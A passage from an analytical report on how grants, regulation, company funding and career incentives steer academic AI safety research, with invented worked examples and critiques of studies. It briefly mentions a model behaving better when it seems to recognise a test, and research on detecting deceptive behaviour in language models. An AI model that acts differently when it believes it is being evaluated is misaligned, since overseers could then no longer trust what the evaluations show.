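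California's November recommendations would reduce this pressure. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. The recommendations concern verification organisations, and although a university could perhaps set one up, an individual professor with a good question would still need to join one or persuade one to take up the question.

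California's proposal does less to help academics publish. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that evaluators would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. A regulator could then act on a danger that the company would rather hide. But if only the regulator reads a report, other researchers can't cite it or test its conclusions.

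A doctoral student might spend a year as an embedded evaluator and find that a model behaves better when it appears to recognise a test. The regulator would receive the full report, but the company might ask the student not to publish because the details would reveal how it trains its models. A delay of 30 business days would hardly affect the thesis, but an indefinite one could leave the student without a chapter. A contract signed in advance could let the company remove specified trade secrets but guarantee publication of the main result. Without that guarantee, a sensible supervisor might advise the student to spend the year on an open model.

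## How competition for grants steers topics

A student can work on an open model without a company's permission but still needs a salary, which in universities usually comes from a grant. The people who award grants therefore influence topics before any research begins. They decide the size of a grant (*G* in the topic-choice formula), and their budgets largely determine the chance of winning one (*p*).

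Private foundations have rapidly increased their spending on AI safety, while the NSF has made far fewer new awards. The effect of either change on what academics study is harder to establish, because researchers can describe the same project differently.

### Private funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest private funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and supporting new organisations) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

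Coefficient Giving doesn't report what share of this money goes to universities, but the largest recipients it names are independent organisations. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, about $300 million in total. University grants can be far smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* reproduces the description of an $863,143 grant for a Princeton project to measure how well AI can do AI research.

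Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each of the main private funders gives. The table lists the funders that expect to give at least $20 million in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How researchers can get money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Calls on set topics; mostly its own search |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No application route |
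| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Occasional calls; mostly its own search |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Mostly its own search |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Open applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Open applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | No open application |
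| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Calls on set topics |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because it includes the whole of two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

The 13 funders on Manifund's full list expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Only six accept general applications, and those six expect to give about $142 million, or 8 per cent of the total. A professor with an unusual idea can get any of the rest only by answering a call on a topic someone else has chosen or by being noticed by a funder's staff.

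Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, mainly funds academic research. In 2025 it gave just over $10 million to 27 AI safety projects, an average of about $370,000 each. FAR.AI, an independent laboratory, raised about three times that total in the same year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Philanthropic funding for AI safety can therefore grow quickly without academic research growing at the same rate.

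### The National Science Foundation

The NSF supports university research in most fields outside medicine. In 2023 it launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme worth about $20 million, with Open Philanthropy. The closest current equivalent is AI Forge, which the NSF runs with DARPA, the US military's research agency. AI Forge funds university-led work on how to interpret, control and test AI systems. Its latest call offers a generous budget of about $1.5 million per award, but the funding lasts only one year and a doctoral thesis takes several.

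Most academics who apply to the NSF use its general programmes, which made far fewer new awards in the financial year that ended in September 2026. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature*, put the expected total at about 6,100, 46 per cent below the 2021 to 2024 average and the lowest in more than 40 years. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported nine days before the year ended that the agency was still more than $1 billion behind on grants.

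One cause is that the NSF now usually pays the full amount of an award at the start, whereas it used to spread the cost of many awards over several years. The same budget therefore covers fewer new projects. For example, a five-year, $500,000 award now takes all $500,000 from this year's budget instead of a $100,000 instalment. This effect should fade once the agency no longer owes instalments on its older awards.

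The other main cause of the shortfall is that the NSF put $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account that its core programmes can't use. An anonymous employee said most of this was for Grand Research Challenges, a White House project that supports fields such as advanced materials and AI. This affects topics more directly, because the money may return to universities, but researchers who want it will have to work on the chosen challenges. Some of the shortfall may be a delay. Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* explains that the agency can spend its 2026 money until September 2027, although it normally commits it within the year.

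The cuts have affected some fields more than others. By August the NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences had made only 84 new awards, about 11 per cent of its usual number. Those awards were mainly for AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, while sociology, political science and economics received none. A sociologist who studies how employers treat older applicants now has a strong reason to study how employers' use of AI affects them. AI safety might therefore gain researchers because of a policy unrelated to safety.

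Other changes increase the government's influence over topics. In June the NSF cut the budgets of many existing programmes. Eos' *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets* reports that anonymous sources suspected the agency was freeing money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme for independent research teams. In August the NSF announced 12 funding calls worth another $1.5 billion. FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding* says the administration presented them as serving its own research priorities. The calls cover fields as broad as physics and biology, so they may leave researchers considerable freedom. The White House budget office has also proposed that political appointees check whether grants advance the president's priorities, according to Galileo's *Trump taglia i finanziamenti alla ricerca di base*.

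The outlook for 2027 depends on Congress. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, calculates that the president's budget request would reduce the success rate of NSF applications from 19 to 7 per cent. Widder has campaigned for the agency for much of his career, but he also points out that Congress rejected a 57 per cent cut in January 2026.

### China

Chinese universities get most of their research money from the state, and independent AI safety work has few private backers there. Astralis is the only funder in Manifund's profiles that names China as a focus. A law in force since 2017 also makes funding harder for foreign foundations by requiring overseas non-profits to register with the police or work through a Chinese partner.

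Even so, China produces a great deal of AI safety research. Two of the top three institutions in ETO's worldwide count of safety articles are Chinese. A country can evidently have a large academic field without large private donors, but it may lack funding for questions that neither the government nor companies want to ask. An American academic whom the NSF turns down can at least try a foundation that disagrees with the government about which risks matter, while a Chinese academic has fewer such alternatives. Any projects that academics don't propose for this reason are missing from the article count.

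### What it takes to move a researcher

Directed funding reserves money for topics the funder has chosen in advance. The funder publishes a call describing the topic, and reviewers choose among the applications. Some calls are narrow. Ohio State's *Event Recap*, a briefing for its professors, lists a Schmidt Sciences call for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, with awards of $300,000 to $1 million. A researcher who wants to study whether users can recognise deception would have to apply elsewhere or change the project.

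The invented researcher from earlier shows how large a directed grant may have to be. After the new rule on hiring tools, complying with it took 4 researcher-months (*k*) for tests of a complete tool (topic A), and topic A was worth 1 month to the researcher. Studying small open models (topic B) was worth 3 months. Suppose a foundation offers a larger grant to bring the researcher back to topic A.

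| Topic A, with *k* at 4 | Chance of a grant, *p* | Size of grant, *G* | Expected grant, *pG* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grant | 0.25 | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Larger grant | 0.25 | 32 | 8 | 3 |
| Larger grant, more applicants | 0.20 | 32 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Still larger grant | 0.20 | 40 | 8 | 3 |

The foundation has to raise the grant from 24 to 32 months to make topic A worth as much as topic B. It must add 8 months to make up a difference of 2 because the researcher has only a one-in-four chance of receiving them. The larger grant also attracts other applicants, and if they reduce the success rate to 20 per cent, the foundation needs to offer 40 months. If the success rate for topic B also fell to 20 per cent, B would be worth only 2.2 months and a grant of 36 months would be enough.

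Lower success rates can change which topics researchers choose, even when no funder favours one. If the success rate for both topics fell to 7 per cent and the grants stayed the same, topic A would be worth −3.3 months and topic B 0.1 months. Inexpensive research depends less on grants, so it loses less when they become scarce. Scarcer grants would therefore favour benchmarks over studies of people, which some researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues already found too expensive.

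The foundation could instead pay for legal help to reduce the time spent on compliance. If this cut *k* from 4 months to 2, topic A would again equal topic B at the original grant size. A lawyer who worked out how the rule applies to one hiring demo could reuse much of the analysis for the next, so helping many laboratories this way would probably cost less than giving each a larger grant.

The calculation still leaves out what a researcher loses by moving to a new topic, such as skills, data, collaborators and standing. For every month this loss sets the researcher back, the grant must provide another four months of money to make the switch worthwhile if the chance of winning is one in four, or another five months if it is one in five.

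Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics, using calls for research on particular topics from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). When scientists apply for grants far from their earlier work, their choices give some indication of how much the money is worth to them. Myers found that even a small change of topic takes a substantial amount of expected funding. He also found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output might more than make up for the added expense.

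Myers studied biomedical scientists, and switching topics could be harder or easier in AI. Studying a different model is easy. But a researcher who has only run benchmarks and wants to study how chatbots affect lonely people needs participants, ethics approval and some knowledge of psychology, so that switch may be as hard as many in biology.

### Real changes and new labels

A grant sometimes clearly brings people into a field. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If number theorists there begin proving results about neural networks, they will have changed topic.

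The Princeton grant is harder to interpret. It came from a call for projects that test AI agents on realistic tasks, and Arvind Narayanan, who leads the project, already studied AI. The call might have led him to a question he would otherwise have ignored, or it might have paid for work he already wanted to do. In the second case, the grant could still be justified if the work would have been smaller or later without it, but the call would have changed the amount of research rather than its direction.

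Researchers can also relabel existing work as safety research. In the invented example, the researcher could continue with topic B but describe it as work on the safety of hiring tools to try to win the foundation's new 32-month grant. If rewriting the application takes half a month and the chance of success is 25 per cent, the relabelled project is worth 6.5 months. Actually testing hiring tools is worth only 3 months, so the larger grant has made relabelling the most attractive choice.

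Reviewers can remove that advantage by recognising relabelled applications. In this example, relabelling is no longer worthwhile once its chance of success falls below about 14 per cent. Reviewers don't need to catch every case, but they need to know the field well enough to tell when only the description has changed.

Funders are aware that applicants may overstate their work's connection to AI's effects on society. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) announces grants to its faculty for research on global health and wellbeing as AI transforms society. It refers them to the funder's list of example projects, which distinguishes work on understanding, governing and preparing for AI's effects from projects that merely use AI. A project that uses AI to diagnose malaria would presumably belong in the second group, even if its application often mentioned the future of AI.

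Political screening can cause relabelling in the opposite direction. HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026) reports that the NIH uses software to scan applications for terms such as "racism", "gender" and "vaccination refusal", and that scientists have reworked some of the flagged applications. The screening has changed the research itself if they dropped part of a study, but not if they changed only the wording. Research on bias in AI could be affected in the same way because it uses much of the same vocabulary.

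Researchers can honestly relabel existing work as safety research. A computer scientist who has spent ten years studying why image-recognition systems fail in fog, for example, was doing safety research in the broad sense before any funder called it that. But a count of safety papers by title would record a new project when the scientist started using the word "safety". To distinguish relabeling from a change in research, a study would have to compare the same person's methods, data and collaborators before and after the grant. Without such comparisons, a rise in safety papers after a funding increase is weak evidence that the research changed.

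### Applications that fail

Every applicant for a grant spends time on the proposal, but only the winners get funded. A success rate of 19 per cent means about five applications for each NSF award, and 7 per cent would mean about 14. Proposals already took up more than a third of the paperwork time in the 2012 workload survey. Some of that time is useful, because writing a proposal can expose a flaw in an experiment before anyone runs it, but researchers probably learn little from rewriting the same idea a third time.

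Small private grants can be even more competitive. In 2026 the new programme grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and funded 33 projects (5.7 per cent), with an average grant of about $30,000. Assuming each unsuccessful applicant spent two working days on the form, together they spent more than four and a half years of work. The $1 million the programme gave away would pay for ten years of work at $100,000 per person per year. Many applicants may have spent only an hour, however, which would make the total much lower.

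Funders can reduce this waste by shortening their applications. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, has a 15-minute application for grants of up to $20,000 and takes about five days to decide. This process is sensible for a small experiment, but such a short form would give reviewers of a three-year university project less chance to notice that the applicant had just relabelled old work.

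Researchers also lose time when funders decide slowly. Two Schmidt Sciences calls on AI safety closed in May 2026, with decisions due that summer, but by 1 November the foundation had not announced any winners. A professor who is waiting can't easily promise a student a position, and a good student may accept another offer. A company laboratory with an internal budget faces less of this risk because it doesn't have to wait for an outside panel before it hires.

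### When funders agree

If several funders want the same kind of research, academics may converge on it even when each funder decides carefully. Coefficient Giving acknowledged this in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) and argued that a wider range of donors would let researchers explore more directions.

There are fewer independent opinions among funders than there are funders, because some rely on the same people. Moskovitz, who provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying the rest. Both men also support Lightcone Commons. The head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. Even the NSF's 2023 programme had Open Philanthropy as a partner.

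Grantmakers who share donors don't necessarily share opinions. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had 12 people in three separate groups recommend grants, and one group recommended $31 million when the fund had expected at most $4 million. But many of these funders concentrate on catastrophic risks. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for people to start new safety organisations, automatically rejects submissions that don't concern catastrophic risks from AI, so it would reject a proposal about unfair hiring tools however well designed it was.

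### A simulated research system

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a version of an experiment that no government is likely to run, in which universities and companies are randomly assigned different funding rules and the results are observed after ten years. A language model plays each researcher. Every simulated year, the researchers choose among 53 directions in computer science and submit real papers from 2016 to 2025 as their own. Other simulated researchers review the papers. Research costs money, and researchers who run out of it leave the simulation.

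Jin and colleagues simulated 150 university researchers, who compete for grants, and 150 industry researchers, who receive internal funding for accepted papers. They compared a version in which a researcher could submit one paper from each completed project with a version in which a researcher could submit two. The total funding for each sector stayed fixed.

| After ten simulated years | One paper per project | Two papers per project |
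|---|---|---|
| University researchers still active | 45% | 31% |
| Industry researchers still active | 87% | 56% |
| University researchers who never won a grant | 39% | 45% |

Doubling the limit produced 77 per cent more accepted papers but left fewer researchers in both sectors. The variety of topics hardly changed. This suggests that a research system can look more productive while many of its researchers run out of money.

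The difference between the sectors is less informative because it follows largely from the starting conditions. Each year of a project costs 10 units. University researchers start with 80 or 160 units, depending on their institution, while industry researchers start with 160 or 320. Every industry researcher can therefore fund ten years of projects without earning anything, but a university researcher who starts with 80 units and wins no grants runs out after eight. The 30 university grants each year are worth 20 units apiece, or 600 in total, while 150 active researchers spend 1,500 a year, so many of them were bound to leave whatever they studied.

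The simulated companies also differ from real ones in how research topics are chosen. Their researchers pick their own directions and earn money by publishing, whereas a real company can tell its staff what to work on and earns money from products. Jin and colleagues give no separate results for AI safety. They also ran only one simulated world for each condition, so the effect of chance is unknown. The comparison therefore can't show whether grants or internal budgets lead to better safety research.

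In the same simulation, researchers who often moved to distant topics had 30 per cent of their papers accepted, compared with 39 per cent for those who stayed close to their earlier work. After ten years, 41 per cent of the first group were still active, compared with about 53 per cent of the second. Researchers who often moved to nearby topics did almost as well as the second group and had more influence. If real academics face similar odds, funders will find it easier to draw them to a neighbouring question than to a new field.

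The simulation can also penalise grant applicants for departing from their past work, but Jin and colleagues set this penalty to zero in the experiments they report. The most adventurous researchers therefore had difficulties even though funders did not deliberately punish changes of topic. Real reviewers may be more cautious, or may follow a call that asks for newcomers. Running the simulation with such calls would be an easy next step, though language models playing scientists would still be poor evidence of how human scientists respond to funding.

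### Directed or open funding

Directed funding makes most sense for problems that researchers are not usually rewarded for studying. For example, a count by Strauss and colleagues showed that universities publish little on how chatbots influence their users. An open competition might not change this, since researchers would mostly propose what they already know how to do. A call for studies of chatbot users would give them a reason to learn new methods, and could attract psychologists who had never considered applying for AI funding.

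Researchers who enter a field for its grants may leave when the funding ends, as many did after the surge in American pathogen research. Some AI safety funders have already proved unreliable. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowships while it reconsiders them. A researcher who leaves an established field for a directed grant may find no further funding when that grant ends. Funders who want researchers to stay with a new topic therefore have good reason to offer longer grants, even if that means making fewer of them.

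The argument for open funding is that nobody knows which safety research will turn out to matter. If a funder misjudges the main danger, all its directed grants will reflect that mistake, whereas researchers who choose their own topics will make different mistakes. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organization gave grantees a lot of flexibility to explore different approaches when the field was small. Flexibility is most useful when little is known, which is still the case for many questions about advanced AI.

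Open competitions have biases too. Reviewers may prefer familiar methods, and applicants who expect this will propose cautious extensions of earlier work. An open competition also can't ensure that anyone studies a particular danger, which is a serious weakness if the danger is urgent. A funder who believes powerful AI may arrive within a few years can't wait for enough professors to become interested.

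The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a partial compromise. About 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to award quickly on their own judgement, so a proposal that most of them dislike can still be funded if one of them supports it. One person's mistake affects only a small part of the budget. The arrangement would protect diversity better if the 40 came from different disciplines and disagreed about which harms matter most. A sociologist with such a budget might fund the hiring study that a funder concerned only with catastrophe would reject.

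## Company money and jobs in university research

The company that sells the hiring tool could pay for the sociologist's study. It would have a financial interest in the answer, and the sociologist might hope for a second grant. Such a tie is a conflict of interest if it could affect the researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. Conflicts of interest are common in university research on AI. Nobody has measured how much they change AI safety research, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, social media and AI research in general.

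### How companies reach academics

| Channel | What the academic gains | Possible effect on topics |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money for staff and equipment | Topics the company likes become easier to fund |
| Free computing | Chips, cloud credits or free use of a model | Experiments that need them become cheaper |
| Part-time post | A second salary, colleagues and inside access | Offending the company becomes costly |
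| Internship | Pay, training and contacts for a student | A thesis may drift towards the company's problems |
| Prospect of a job | A possible future salary | Skills that companies want become more attractive |

The topic-choice formula already covers grants (*G*) and free computing, which reduces the research cost (*c*). The other channels need a new term for the expected loss from displeasing a present or future employer. Before the new rule, the invented researcher valued testing a hiring tool at 4 months and studying small open models at 3. Suppose the researcher also has a part-time post, worth 10 months, at the company that sells the tool, and sees a one-in-five chance of losing it over a damaging result. The expected loss of 2 months lowers the value of testing the tool from 4 months to 2, so the researcher studies open models instead. This can happen without any threat from the company,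 and even if nobody there knows that the researcher considered testing the tool.

In Harvard Gazette's *I don't know if this is going to turn out well* (2026), Michael Brenner describes spending five days checking an AI-assisted proof about the equations of fluid flow and not being quite convinced by it. Brenner is one of Harvard's first Catalyst Professors, a role that encourages collaboration with the private sector, in his case with Google. The proof came from Google's competitor OpenAI. Brenner had an obvious scientific reason to care about the proof, because he had worked on the problem as a graduate student, but his role could also have given him a reason to be harsh. Readers who know about his tie to Google can check his assessment for bias, though the tie alone doesn't show that he was biased.

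The prospect of a company job is harder to detect than a job a researcher already holds. A doctoral student may choose to study alignment rather than the effects of chatbots on lonely people because AI companies are hiring for alignment. No company has paid the student, so the student has nothing to disclose.

### Questions, results and publication

Companies can influence which questions academics ask, what results they get and which ones they publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies influence the questions partly by funding sound research that draws attention away from their products. For example, Coca-Cola funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity, and Facebook argued in its own study that its users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm was. An AI company could similarly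 fund research on teaching people to spot a chatbot's mistakes. That research might be useful, but it would treat the mistakes as a problem for users to solve, rather than the company.

Choices about method can change results without any fraud. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical standards in two studies involving Meta, Facebook's owner. In a company study of users' well-being, researchers counted a benefit as significant if the probability of seeing so large an effect by chance was below 10 per cent. A later study with academics estimated that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. The probability of seeing so large an effect by chance was 1.5 per cent, but it rose to 7.6 per cent after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. The researchers treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the first study's standard. The correction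 is good practice, however, and the studies were more than a decade apart, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone chose a standard to suit Meta.

A company that controls the product can also change what academics measure. Academics registered their plans in advance for a study of the 2020 American election. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which it did not disclose when the study appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. Registration makes it harder to bury an unwelcome result, but it can't stop a company from changing its product during a study or affect which studies people plan.

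Companies have the most power over publication when academics depend on them for data or jobs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected from the platform or pay $42,000 a month. A company that only gives a university money has no comparable power over a finished paper, although it can stop funding the university.

### How common company ties are

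Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The papers were on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Bosten and Kleinberg used lists of company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" to classify each author's employer, and counted a conflict of interest whenever at least one author had a company affiliation. By that measure, 27.65 per cent of the papers had a conflict. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 per cent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024.

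About nine in ten of these papers also had an author outside industry, so the figure mostly reflects joint work. The measure is crude, because it includes any paper with even one company author but doesn't count a professor who has a Google grant and lists only a university. Bosten and Kleinberg say that a conflict of interest need not be a problem in itself, and they didn't test whether the papers with company authors reached different conclusions.

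Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) studied funding instead of employers in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. They collected 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and identified funders mainly from the acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from less than 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These are minimum figures because authors sometimes forget to thank a funder and may not mention free computing.

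| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Average age of cited work, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.79 years |
| Government or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 5.03 years |

The median company-funded paper had nearly twice as many citations as the median paper with public or charitable funding. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8 per cent.

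They also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had high impact, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding. These figures appear to come from dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. If a collection of papers doubles in size at the same quality, its h-index less than doubles. This calculation therefore favours the smaller, company-funded group, whereas comparing the medians does not.

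The evidence that company money narrows research is weaker. The paper's full title refers to "greater insularity", and company-funded papers do cite one another somewhat more than other papers cite them. But this tendency to cite within the group is even stronger among other funded papers and among unfunded papers. Company-funded and unfunded papers differ by only about three months in the age of the work they cite. Company-funded papers direct 77 per cent of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75 per cent for other funded papers and 72 per cent for unfunded ones. None of this shows a large effect on topics, though fields as broad as "artificial intelligence" could hide one.

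### The tobacco comparison

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla compared how large technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies once did. They argued that both industries used academic funding to appear socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, shape the questions scientists asked, and find sympathetic academics whose views could help them. They also found that a large majority of the computer scientists they studied at four leading North American universities had at some point worked for a large technology company or received funding from one.

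The comparison with tobacco is most convincing as a warning about what a threatened industry can do. Tobacco companies hid evidence of harm for decades, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that scientists funded by the tobacco industry were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But an AI company can profit from fixing some of its product's faults, while a cigarette maker had no equally profitable way to stop cigarettes from causing cancer. The comparison therefore fits research on harm to third parties, or research that might lead to regulation, better than it fits most work on alignment.

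Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence, and that some opponents of AI regulation now use similar language. Their main concern is that companies hold much of the evidence, so a government that waits for proof before requiring openness may never get that proof. This is a good argument for rules that produce information. The similarity in language is a much weaker argument, because people also ask for evidence when it is lacking.

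They complain in particular about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article whose 17 authors wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of them had company roles that the article didn't mention. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks and World Labs. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them.

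The complaint about disclosure is justified, because policymakers who saw only university names could reasonably have assumed that the authors had nothing to lose from regulation. But the missing affiliations don't make the article's argument wrong. Casper and colleagues name no such ties for the other 12 authors, and they warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single camp.

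### From "funded by" to "biased by"

Medical studies funded by a company tend to favour the company's product. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as studies without industry money to report a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. This difference doesn't show that money changed any scientist's mind, because the companies may have chosen scientists who already agreed with them.

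Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". In their example, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and the funding helped those scientists gain prominence.

An invented case shows how this could happen in AI safety. Ten teams study whether chatbots make people dependent. Five run two-week experiments, which usually find no harm, and five follow users for a year and usually find some. If each team publishes one paper a year, the findings are about evenly divided. A company then funds only the short experiments, and those five teams begin to publish three papers a year each. Now 15 of every 20 papers come from short experiments, so most papers report no harm. Checking each paper for bias would reveal nothing wrong, because every team has kept the same method and reported its results honestly.

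Selection can also be harmless. Companies have good reason to fund strong research groups, which would be widely cited whoever paid them, and to fund work that many people can use. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a free software library from Meta that much of AI research relies on. Company money may also allow a safety study that no one else would have funded. An academic who accepts free computing from a company to find faults in language models may have a conflict of interest and still leave the public better informed.

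A better test would follow the same academics before and after they took company money and compare them with similar academics who took none. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a similar before-and-after study for researchers who join companies.

### A fund with company contributors

The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is harder to classify because companies contribute to it but a government body runs it. The project began in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The total reached £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

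The project also offers grantees free computing. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that helps fund the project, put Amazon's contribution at up to £5 million in cloud credits. These credits are most useful to projects that need a lot of computing.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first funding round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems. About 7.5 per cent of applicants succeeded, and the £27 million in funding works out to an average of £450,000 per project.

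OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence the selection process and only increases the number of approved projects the fund can afford. At the average project size, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. The timing partly supports OpenAI's claim. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before the company's contribution became public, so applicants can't have written their proposals to please a contributor they didn't know about.

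The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants that Anthropic and Amazon are among the funders, and that each funder "may review and score" applications by its own criteria. It doesn't say which funders will do so. It also asks reviewers to consider how research fits the needs of industry or regulators. An applicant could reasonably conclude that a project useful to AI companies had a better chance of being funded.

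OpenAI's promise covers the choice among applications, but it can't cover the fund's scope. The fund supports research on preventing AI systems from acting dangerously against people's intentions, which excludes a study of unfair hiring tools. The Institute set this scope before OpenAI joined, but OpenAI chose to add its money to this fund rather than one for research on chatbot users. A company can therefore increase the amount of research on a topic without having any role in choosing applications.

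The promise also can't control what applicants expect. Suppose an academic could propose either a general method for supervising models or a study of a flaw in one contributor's chatbot. The academic believes, perhaps wrongly, that the second proposal has a 6 per cent chance of being funded instead of 7.5 per cent. If the grant would fund 48 researcher-months, that belief lowers the expected funding for the critical study by about 0.7 researcher-months. This would sway only someone nearly indifferent between the two, but the possibility of a future job at the company could easily matter more. If the academic chose the general method, the reviewers would never see the critical proposal.

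Advisers can create a similar impression. The UK AI Security Institute lists experts who guide the project, among them a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. It describes another, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, but he also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't mean that either adviser favoured a company, but listing every relevant post would let applicants and readers judge for themselves.

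A second round could have provided some evidence about expectations. Researchers could have compared its proposals with those from before OpenAI joined, to see whether fewer examined OpenAI's products. The UK AI Security Institute originally planned to open applications in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants should follow. It gives no reason, but it says the first round awarded more than £27 million, so a second would probably have needed new money.

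### Academics who leave

A company that hires an academic gains much more control than one that pays for a project. bb.lv's *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (2026), an article by economists about their own research, follows the careers of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. The economists linked publications to the Census Bureau's records of workers and employers, which show job changes more reliably than affiliations on papers do. The share of researchers working in business rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019, and the pay gap between companies and universities increased fivefold.

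That share may have risen because companies hired more new graduates than universities did, rather than because one in five academics left. The average age of company researchers fell from 39 to 37 while that of academics stayed at 42, which fits this explanation. But the economists also found that the best researchers increasingly moved from universities to large companies. The figures cover AI research as a whole and end before ChatGPT appeared, so they may understate how attractive company jobs are now.

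*Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) argues that when researchers leave universities for AI companies, society may lose the expertise to govern what those companies build. Company researchers use models that are months ahead of the public ones. At OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. If most people who understand such systems work for the companies that own them, governments will have few independent experts to ask. Universities will also have fewer people to train the next generation. A professor who supervises five doctoral students at a time, each for five years, trains about one new researcher a year.

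The loss may be smaller than this suggests. A safety researcher may prevent more harm inside a company than by criticising it from outside, and some return with knowledge that academics lack. Governments can also hire back some of the expertise. The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But former employees may own shares or be bound by confidentiality agreements, so a regulator that relied on them alone would not be fully independent of the companies.

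### Disclosure, pooled funds and levies

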